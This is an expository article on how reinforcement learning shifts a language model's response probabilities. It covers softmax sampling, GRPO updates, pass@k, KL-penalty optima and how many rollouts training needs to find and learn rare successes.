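# Very Low Base-Model Probability and What Reinforcement Learning Can Reach

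## How reinforcement learning changes the probability of a response

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on scores for its own attempts, without giving it worked solutions to copy. Developers apply it to large language models after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Attempts at mathematics and programming problems are easy to score because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable. The gains can be large. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base this way, and its accuracy per attempt on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 10% to 19%.

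Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a language model. The model already gives every possible response some probability, however small, so one can describe any result of RL as a change in existing probabilities. How informative that description is depends on how small those probabilities were and whether training had a realistic chance of finding the responses.

### From scores to text

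A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the token drawn is one that marks the end.

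Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 3, 1 and −2. Raising e to each score gives 20.09, 2.72 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum, 22.94, gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. A power of e is always positive, so even a token with a very low score has some probability.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote 3,248 tokens on average for each competition problem. If each token in a response of that length had a probability of 99%, the whole response would have a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A tiny probability for one response is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model can solve the problem, because many other responses may also be correct, including some that differ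 only by a comma. The useful quantity is the success probability, which is the total probability of all the responses to a prompt that would earn the reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) defines a model's chance of proving a theorem in this way.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

People rarely sample from the plain softmax. They often divide every score by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A T below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and moves probability towards the most probable tokens, while a T above 1 does the reverse. People also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%.

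| Token | Score | Plain softmax | Top-k with k = 2 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.6, then top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 87.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 11.8% | 11.9% | 3.4% | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues made the case for truncation in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling. They found that plain sampling from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens are together sampled often enough to derail a passage.

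A temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer, and truncation can set their probability to zero. In the last column of the table, token B's probability has dropped from roughly one in eight to zero. That column uses T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which are common settings in this literature and the ones Zhang and colleagues used to compare models before and after RL. A measured success rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The best settings also depend on how many attempts the model gets. For one mid-sized code model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, because varied samples are more useful when the model gets many attempts.

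### One training step

In RL, the model is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses, and training can change that distribution. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training and then scored. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and is usually 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced it, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) still describes it as the predominant choice. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts from the current policy and assigns each a reward. It calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A gradient step then adjusts the model's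 weights to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable in their contexts and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

In a group of 16 responses with one success, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about +3.9, and each failure gets −0.0625 / 0.242, about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A lone success is therefore weighted almost four times as heavily as one among eight, which helps reinforce rare behaviour, provided it appears in the group.

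Every token in the successful rollout receives the same +3.9, including tokens in detours and incorrect steps, because the reward doesn't indicate which steps mattered.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. At the standard setting, it stops pushing up a token in a successful rollout once the token's probability reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts unlikely tokens more. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is unrestricted because its limit is above 100%. *DAPO* loosens the upper limit to 1.28. Both limits apply only within one batch, and the next batch starts from the new probability. At the 1.2 limit, 22 full increases in a row would take a token from 1% to past 50%, if it kept appearing in successful rollouts. Small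 changes also multiply across a response, so when fifty tokens each become 1.02 times as probable, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as probable.

After hundreds of such steps, the model's next-token probabilities are nearly unchanged at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after RL on the same text. They were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Where they differed, probability had mostly moved among tokens that already had a realistic chance of being chosen.

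The few token choices that RL changes can account for most of its gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues let their base model write, but inserted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model itself. Forcing only the first word, "Alright", raised it to 13.2%. Each inserted token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a few of them can change the whole solution. The experiment covers one RL run on a small model and doesn't show how the RL model came to favour those tokens.

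### When every rollout fails

If all sixteen rollouts are wrong, the average reward is 0, every reward equals the average, and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so practical code adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) He and colleagues point out that the group then contributes no gradient, apart from any separate penalty for drifting away from the base model. Near misses in the group therefore get no more credit than gibberish.

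A group in which every rollout succeeds is equally uninformative. *DAPO* therefore discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Before training, He and colleagues chose nearly all their theorems from a set that a compute-intensive search had already shown to be provable, since the model would learn nothing from a theorem it never proves.

Other algorithms also have this problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group average. If every rollout fails, PPO can still lower some probabilities, but it has no successful response to make more likely.

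The lack of signal applies to one prompt in one step. Other prompts in the batch still change the weights, and the same prompt may come up again after the policy has changed.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The standard way to report success over several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the success probability on a problem is p and the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

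pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When p is 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is 9.6% and pass@100 is 63.4%, so all 100 attempts fail more than a third of the time. The formula also gives the chance that a GRPO group contains a success to learn from, which is only about 15% for 16 rollouts at p = 1%.

In practice p is unknown, so most later work estimates pass@k with a method from Chen and colleagues. They draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the first formula gives an answer that is too low on average. With 2 correct out of 200, for instance, the estimate of pass@100 is 63% by substitution and 75% by Chen and colleagues' method.

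Benchmarks report the average of pass@k over many problems, which can hide large differences in success rate between problems. Zhang and colleagues' base model had a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 30%. If its success rate had been 10% on every problem, pass@16 would have been 81%. The model's successes were evidently concentrated in a minority of the problems, and its success rate on the rest was far below 10%. Chen and colleagues saw the same spread in their code model, whose single-attempt success rates on three sample problems were 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

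### What "base model" means

Strictly, a base model is one fresh from pre-training, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, but many papers use the term for whatever checkpoint RL starts from. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as its main base model. This is a distilled model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from pre-trained models for its main mathematics tests and an instruction-tuned model for code, and includes a distilled model in a further analysis.

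Calling a distilled model a "base model" can mislead. A distilled model has already learned from its teacher's long chains of reasoning, so a strategy that was extremely rare after pre-training may be routine by the time RL begins. If RL then adds little, part of the reason may be that distillation had already made such strategies common. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that current RL methods could elicit advanced reasoning from GPT-2.

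### The dispute

Yue and colleagues hold that RL makes existing solutions more frequent and creates no new ones, since base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. *DeepSeekMath* had suggested much the same a year earlier. In a small test of this idea, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards when it always chose its most probable next token. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each, but these successes were not rare, since nearly a quarter of its single samples were already correct. Others hold that RL can create new behaviour. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL on a checkpoint from partway through pre-training raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites experiments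 by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately learned through RL to apply one to the output of the other. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish raising the probability of what a model "could already produce" from changing what it can practically reach. Both sides of the debate rely on the idea of what a model could already produce, which has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the number of samples and the checkpoint. Qu concludes that the answer depends on the state of the base model.

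## Nominal support: whether a nonzero probability means anything

In the most literal sense, a base model can already produce any response to which it gives a probability above zero. These responses make up the model's nominal support. Under certain assumptions, RL provably cannot take a policy outside this set. But a language model's nominal support includes almost any text within its length limit, good or bad, so this barely restricts what RL can reach.

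### The argument from zero probability

Wu and colleagues gave the proof in the first version of their paper, in July 2025. It concerns a correct response to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, and it rests on four premises:

1. Training starts from the base model, so the policy's initial probability for this response is zero.
2. The algorithm learns only from responses that it samples from the current policy.
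3. A response with zero probability never appears in a sample, so it never earns a reward.
4. Learning from other responses does not lift its probability above zero.

The probability is therefore still zero after the first update. The same reasoning applies to every later update, so training never finds the response.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 describes GRPO and similar methods, and developers can make it false by mixing in solutions from other sources. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest hybrid methods that put some probability on neglected kinds of solution. Premise 4 would hold if the policy were a table with a separate entry for each response, but a neural network computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so learning from one response changes the probabilities of others.

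Premise 1 fails for language models, since a plain softmax with finite scores gives every response some probability. Wu and colleagues concede in the same paper that exact zeros are rare in practice. Without zeros, the theorem has little practical use. It implies, for instance, that with unlimited samples an RL-trained model can't solve any problem that its base model can't. This is trivially true, because with unlimited samples both models solve every problem that has a correct response of permitted length.

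### Where exact zeros occur

Exact zeros do arise from the way people run a model, mainly from truncated sampling. In the earlier three-token example, a temperature of 0.6 followed by top-p 0.95 reduced token B's probability from 11.8% to zero, so no number of samples at those settings would produce it.

Truncation can rule out most of the long responses that the plain model would write, even if it removes little probability at each position. If it removed 1% of the probability at each position, a response sampled from the plain softmax would have about a 0.004% chance (0.99 to the power of 1,000) of reaching 1,000 tokens without using a forbidden token. Other correct responses might survive truncation. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, so even their largest samples came only from the truncated model.

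These zeros needn't last through training, however, because premise 4 fails for them. Truncation prevents token B from being sampled, but the network still computes a score for it. If learning from other responses lowered token A's score from 3 to 2.7, A's probability at a temperature of 0.6 would drop from 96.5% to 94.4%. That is below the 95% cutoff, so top-p sampling would include B again, at 5.6%, even though B had never been sampled during training.

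A length limit also gives some responses zero probability. Wu and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens, so the model could not complete a proof that needs 40,000 in their tests, whatever scores it gave the tokens.

Rounding can also make a token's probability exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so this happens to any token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. Multiplying token probabilities together can round the probability of a whole response to zero, which is why programs usually add their logarithms instead. A zero product doesn't affect sampling, because the sampler draws one token at a time and never uses the product.

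### What a KL penalty permits

Some RL recipes charge the policy for moving away from the base model, and this might seem to restore the limit. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln[π(y)/π_base(y)] over responses y sampled from the policy π. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus the charge:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_base(y)],

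where r(y) is the reward and both sums run over all responses to one prompt. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take the logarithm of the second formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_base(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the first formula cancels every π_base and leaves

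J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So J is highest when π = π*.

The exponential is always positive and finite, so with a penalty of any size, the best policy gives a response zero probability exactly when the base model does. The two therefore have the same nominal support, which for a plain softmax includes every response.

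What the penalty does limit is how far a probability can rise. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If the base model's success probability is p, the best policy's success probability p* satisfies

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

With this penalty, training can multiply the odds of success by e^(1/β). Raising a success probability from 10⁻¹² to one half requires a factor of 10¹², so 1/β has to be about 27.6 and β about 0.036. At β = 0.05, the factor is only 4.9 × 10⁸, and the success probability ends at about 0.0005.

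| β | Factor on the odds | Final success probability, starting from 10⁻⁶ | Final success probability, starting from 10⁻¹² | Starting probability that ends at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 2.2% | 0.000002% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.8% | 0.05% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.0362 | 10¹² | 99.9999% | 50% | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

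The result is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. Reducing β by about a quarter, from 0.05 to 0.0362, raises the success rate from one in 2,000 to one in two. Going from 10⁻¹² to one half requires a KL divergence of at least 13.1. At β = 0.05, this incurs a KL penalty of at least 0.66, which is more than the 0.5 the policy gains in average reward.

Developers can get around even this limit by resetting the reference model. ProRL, a recipe for long RL runs, does this periodically, so the penalty measures distance from a recent policy instead of the original one. Wu and colleagues tested models trained with this recipe. If each round of training between resets reached its optimum at β = 0.05, the first would raise the success probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.05%, and the second would raise it to 99.9996%.

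As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution with the incorrect responses removed and the rest rescaled. This limiting distribution has a success probability of 100%, however small p was, provided p wasn't zero. With no penalty at all, the objective is just the average reward, so all policies that always succeed are equally good, including one that always gives a response the base model could never have produced.

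All of this describes the best policy, which a real training run may never get close to. The formula assumes that training can find successes and make them more likely, but at a success probability of 10⁻¹², a policy needs a trillion rollouts on average to produce one. The penalty can make a rare success not worth having, but keeping the penalty small doesn't ensure that training will find one.

### One response or all the successful ones

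The calculations above use the success probability. The same calculations for one exact response would be misleading, because every long response is fantastically improbable.

A token with probability q contributes −ln q nats of surprisal, so an average of 0.5 nats per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 61%. At that rate, a typical 1,000-token response has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻²¹⁷. Such a response is ordinary, and its probability is this low only because the model could have written about e⁵⁰⁰ similar ones. If half of them are correct, the success probability is one half, even though in practice no correct response would come up twice.

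Figures from Wu and colleagues suggest that, in a real model, RL can change the probability of individual responses enormously while changing the chance of success only modestly. On mathematics benchmarks, their main base model wrote 10,422 tokens on average, with an average uncertainty of 0.44 per token. After RL, the averages were 6,479 tokens and 0.52. If those uncertainties are in nats, a typical response had a probability of very roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ before training and 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ after it. Typical responses became about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as probable, mainly because they got shorter, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

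Most of the improbability in a long solution comes from choices that don't matter, such as wording, notation and the order of routine steps. An improbable choice lowers the chance of success only if no other choice would work. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on an idea that can only be expressed with five particular tokens, each with a probability of one in a million. Those five tokens limit the probability of success to about 10⁻³⁰. The other 995 may make that exact text another 10²⁰⁰ times less likely without making the theorem any harder to prove.

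Whether a response counts as a success also depends on the grader. When Wu and colleagues tested models on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, the base model often gave right answers in the wrong format. It put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the grader accepted only the right-hand side. They changed the prompts and the grading program so that such answers counted. Under the original rules, a base model could factorise every number correctly and still have a success probability close to zero, and RL could raise that probability a great deal by teaching only the format.

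A lenient grader causes the opposite error. If it accepts one incorrect answer in 10,000, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 56% chance of getting credit for it within 8,192 samples. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare errors of this kind can affect their results at large sample sizes.

The difference between a response and a set of responses also matters for how Wu and colleagues repaired their theorem. They conceded that exact zeros are rare, so they replaced zero with a small cutoff, ε, and counted a correct response as within the model's reach only if its probability was above ε. They argued that anything rarer would be "effectively invisible to the training algorithm". They also acknowledged that training may gradually raise the probability of responses that start with a negligible one, which the original theorem did not allow for.

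The new definition doesn't work if read literally. Their largest budget for mathematics was 8,192 samples per problem, which suggests a cutoff of around one in 8,192, and hardly any long response is that probable under any model. Their actual results avoided this difficulty because they counted problems rather than individual responses. For AIME 2025, their four categories (solved by both models, by only one or the other, or by neither) add up to the 30 problems in the set.

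The later version of the paper makes this explicit. It counts a problem as within a model's reach if at least one response passes the grader within a stated number of samples. It concludes that, in practice, the RL-trained models can still solve most of the problems their base models could solve, but lose more problems than they gain. This is a much better claim than the theorem because it depends on a sample size, the experiments could have shown the opposite, and further training could change the result.

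### The network and the procedure it has learned

One can also defend the idea that RL is confined to what the base model can do by accepting that a network can emit any output but denying that every possible output reflects an ability.

If a neural network is trained to act as a calculator and its last layer is a softmax, it will assign some tiny probability to answering "duck" when the prompt is "2 + 2 =". But the procedure the network has learned is arithmetic, which never gives "duck". If the sampler draws that token, the learned procedure has broken down for that one step and the output is noise, so it is not evidence of what the calculator can do.

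The same applies to a language model and a very hard proof. Suppose someone obtains a proof written in the year 3000 and forces a present-day model to output it token by token, overriding the model's own choices. The model gives every token in the proof a nonzero probability, so the whole proof is in its nominal support. Yet the model's computation needn't correspond to any reasoning it could follow, and may be as meaningless as the calculator's "duck".

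On this view, drawing more samples at first turns up unusual but genuine products of the learned procedure. With vastly more samples, such as a googol (10¹⁰⁰), the new outputs are increasingly accidents in which the procedure has failed and the network behaves much like one with random weights. Pre-training creates the procedure, and RL makes small changes to it and selects the best responses it can produce. This would explain why RL works on pre-trained models but not on networks with random weights. It also gives the claim that "RL only brings out what is already there" a meaning that could be false.

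The argument makes a real distinction, but it doesn't establish the limit, mainly because it treats the learned procedure as fixed. RL changes the weights that determine that procedure. When a slightly unusual line of reasoning earns a reward, training makes it more common, and the next round of samples comes from the updated policy. Over many rounds, these changes can compound, and the policy may move from responses the original procedure favoured to ones it would hardly ever have produced. Only experiments can show whether real training runs go that far. The calculator example can't settle the question because nobody in it rewards the network for saying "duck".

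A low success probability is also poor evidence that a response lies outside the procedure. A task with twenty steps, each with a 50% chance of succeeding, has a success probability of about one in a million even though every step is routine.

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get enough samples, but this pass@k comparison can't show whether RL taught the model something new. The result fits equally well with RL only selecting from an existing procedure and with RL teaching something new while making the model's responses less varied, because the more varied model gains more from extra samples.

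The boundary is also hard to locate in a language model. We can easily say that "duck" falls outside arithmetic because we know what arithmetic allows, but nobody has a comparable description of what a language model has learned. Forcing a token doesn't necessarily disrupt the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model made good use of the RL model's tokens, though this is weak evidence about the far tail because most of the tokens that RL promotes were already plausible to the base model. But even the proof from the future would probably contain long stretches that a present-day model could easily predict given the earlier lines. Any breakdown might be confined to the few tokens that introduce the new ideas.

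Whether RL "only" makes existing responses more frequent matters less than it might seem, because a model that goes from one success in 10³⁰ attempts to one in two has gained something of great practical value either way.

### A random generator as a test case

A program that picks every token uniformly at random clearly has no abilities, so it is a good test for any definition of what a model can do.

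A generator that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has at least a 10⁻²⁵ chance of solving a problem whose grader accepts some five-token answer. Its nominal support likewise includes a solution to every problem with a finite answer, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. By this measure, a good language model with truncated sampling may do worse than the random generator, because it never solves a problem if truncation removes every correct response.

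The KL formula gives an equally odd result when the generator is the base model. A penalty weight β of about 0.017 is small enough to raise the success probability from 10⁻²⁵ to one half at the optimum, and as β approaches zero, that probability approaches one. The formula is correct, but nobody could find that optimum by sampling from the generator.

The distinction between network and procedure doesn't exclude the generator either. Its procedure is to pick tokens at random, and a correct proof is a normal result of that procedure. But its answers have no connection to the problem, since it is just as likely to write the same text in response to a different question. A nonzero success probability is therefore evidence of ability only to the extent that it exceeds what blind guessing would achieve.

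On some popular benchmarks, random guessing can reach a high pass@k given enough attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. Its pass@k is 3% at 32 attempts, 63% at 1,000 and 99.97% at 8,192. That last figure is higher than the scores Wu and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts, which were 93.3% for their main base model and 83.3% for the RL-trained one.

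Both models score far higher than a uniform guesser on a single attempt, but their answers cluster on a few candidates, so they can miss a number that a guesser would hit. Still, one success in 8,192 attempts can mean little on a test like this, since uniform guessing would produce about eight. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the general point that pass@k at large k mixes real capability with random chance, especially when the possible answers are few. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by accident.

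A small k avoids most lucky guesses, but it also misses rare genuine successes. A better remedy is to use tasks that guessing has almost no chance of solving at any practical k, such as writing a long program that has to pass many tests or a formal proof that a computer checks line by line.

### The tail as smoothing

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt et al., 2022) treats a language model's distribution as a mixture of two parts, which makes the calculator argument more precise. One part reflects what the model has learned about which tokens can come next. The other is smoothing, which spreads a small amount of probability over tokens that the context gives no particular reason to expect.

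Smoothing exists because of how researchers train and evaluate language models. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is zero, the error is infinite, so a model that may be given unexpected text does better if it assigns every token a little probability.

Older language models kept the two parts separate by design. An n-gram model counts how often each word followed each short sequence of words in its training text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. Nearly all possible sequences have a count of zero, so researchers added smoothing explicitly, for instance by mixing in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

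Hewitt and colleagues show that an n-gram model writes locally coherent text without smoothing but nonsense with uniform smoothing. Once the sampler draws a word that had zero probability before smoothing, the last four words form a sequence that the model hasn't seen. The model has no counts for that sequence, so the next word comes from the smoothing alone and is random too. This produces another unseen sequence, and the text rarely recovers. If smoothing supplied 1% of the probability at each word, 63% of texts would start turning into nonsense within 100 words.

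For such a model, the distinction between a network and its learned procedure is exact, because the counts are the procedure, the uniform part is the noise, and one can check which of them produced any given word. Truncated sampling is an attempt to recover that separation in neural models, where nobody added the smoothing by hand or can simply remove it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore call it "desmoothing".

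The idea also explains why a tiny probability can mean different things. Suppose that 1% of a model's probability at some position is smoothing, spread uniformly over 100,000 tokens, so that every token gets at least 10⁻⁷. A token at 10⁻⁷ then gets all its probability from smoothing, and nothing the model has learned favours it. A token at 10⁻⁴ is still rare, but its probability is a thousand times the minimum, so something the model has learned must favour it. In practice, the minimum varies between tokens and its size is unknown, but we can still compare a correct rare token with incorrect ones that look equally odd. If the correct token isn't more probable, its probability reflects no knowledge of the answer.

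The analogy has limits. A 5-gram model has no data to predict from after an unfamiliar sequence, whereas a neural network uses everything written so far and can often recover from a strange token. Cutoffs based on probability alone can also discard valid tokens, as top-p sampling did with token B. And smoothing describes the model at one moment, so it doesn't limit what a token's probability can become after training changes the weights.

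Whether a tiny probability reflects smoothing or rare knowledge affects what the model learns from a success during RL. An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation. Reinforcing the guess mostly teaches the model the answer to that one problem, while reinforcing a rare but sensible step may also make that step more common on other problems.

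## Exploration budget: how rare a success training can still find

An outcome reward can reinforce only successes that appear in rollouts, so the number of rollouts in a run, its exploration budget, limits how rare a success training can find. If the success probability stays at p, the chance that N rollouts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, by the pass@k formula. A 95% chance requires (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3/p for small p because ln 20 ≈ 3. For a success with a probability of one in 1,000, a 95% chance therefore takes about 3,000 rollouts.

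### A worked budget

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to write programs for puzzles based on the browser game Manufactoria. Each training step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. After a warm-up with partial credit, the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Those 450 steps amount to 345,600 rollouts, enough for a 95% chance of at least one success if each rollout has a one in 115,000 chance of succeeding.

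That figure assumes that all the puzzles depend on one skill, so a success on any of them counts. There were 742 training puzzles, so each came up about 29 times in 450 steps and received about 466 rollouts. If nothing learned on one puzzle helped with another, the chance of success on a given puzzle would need to be at least one in 155 per rollout to give the same 95% chance of at least one success.

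Whether training finds a success depends on how likely the model is to produce one, even when there are few possible answers. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) used GRPO to train a policy to enter a three-colour passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the policy started at 60% success and reached 100% within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, groups of 256 rollouts contained no success and the policy learned nothing. Independent rollouts can repeat the same wrong combinations indefinitely, whereas a systematic search would rule out each one after trying it.

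### Why one success is rarely enough

Each success raises the probability of another by only a limited factor. Suppose a skill depends on one token with probability p, and each success multiplies that probability by 1.2, the most that GRPO's standard clipping allows in one batch. The first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, the second 1/(1.2p), the third 1/(1.44p), and so on. These waits add up to 6/p. If p starts at one in 100,000, the total is 600,000 rollouts, or nearly 800 steps of the size Sun and colleagues used. The first four waits take up half of that total, although the token needs about 60 increases to reach a probability of one half. This compounding alone would produce a long plateau followed by a sudden rise.

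With *DAPO*'s looser limit of 1.28, the waits add up to 4.6/p. *Sparse but Critical* compared the two limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the looser one let RL change more token positions, including more where the base model was confident and every alternative was therefore rare. But clipping sets only the maximum increase, and a small learning rate may keep each increase well below it. If each success raised the probability by 2%, the waits would add up to 51/p.

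A lone success also produces a noisy update, because GRPO reinforces its irrelevant tokens along with the useful ones. When a group contains several successes, GRPO consistently reinforces the features they share, while the accidental ones partly cancel out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update increases with the number of successes in the group.

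The rare solution's probability can fall between successes. All prompts share the same weights, so rewarding a familiar method on some prompts can make it more dominant on all of them. Failed rollouts also lower the probability of the tokens they contain, including some that the rare solution may need. If each success raises the probability by the 1.2-fold limit, recovering from a halving takes four successes.

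The same thing can happen on a single prompt that has both a common and a rare solution. *F-GRPO* (2026) calls an update a "tail miss" when its group contains no rollout with the rare solution. If half of all rollouts succeed by the common method and 1% by the rare one, about 85% of groups of 16 produce a tail miss. The update then makes the common solution more probable and may make the rare one less probable.

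Rare successes sometimes disappear during training. *ROSS* (2026) followed one algebra problem through a run, sampling eight responses at each of five checkpoints, and found 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 correct answers. If the success rate had stayed at the 25% of the first three checkpoints, the chance that all 16 responses at the last two would fail was 1%. The problem is an illustration in the paper, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

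Larger counts are harder to interpret because sampling noise also makes problems appear newly solved or newly lost. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and tested each problem with 64 rollouts at successive checkpoints. In one short stretch of training, 120 problems went from no successes to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none. Even a problem with a constant success probability of 1% would appear newly solved in a quarter of such comparisons and newly lost in another quarter.

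A model can start failing problems that it seems to have mastered. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reviewed problems on which all 16 rollouts had once succeeded, and about 21% of the 1,275 reviews included at least one failure. Some of that is noise, but failures increased with the delay before the review, which points to real forgetting.

### How many successes training needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare success must recur before training starts to work. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simulated games. In these games a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A good player tries the key a couple of times and then switches. To control how rare timely switching was before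 RL began, the researchers varied how often the games showed it.

For each RL run, the base model was used to calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win. Across 400 runs, this number predicted which ones would learn to switch. About one run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was 10, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80.

When successes are rare, few groups contain more than one, so the expected number of successful groups is roughly Np. A 50% chance of learning the skill therefore requires N ≈ 35/p rollouts, more than ten times the number needed to be fairly sure of seeing one success. By this standard, the 345,600 rollouts in the earlier example could teach a skill with an initial success rate of about one in 10,000, whereas they could find a single success at a rate of one in 115,000.

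The number of groups mattered more than the number of rollouts. With 102,400 rollouts, the success rate climbed in nine runs out of ten when the groups had 4 or 16 rollouts each, but in only one out of ten when they had 256. This is because a second success in a group adds little to the first.

A larger budget could also make it possible to learn behaviour that had looked unlearnable. When timely switches made up at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch. RL instead reduced the base model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

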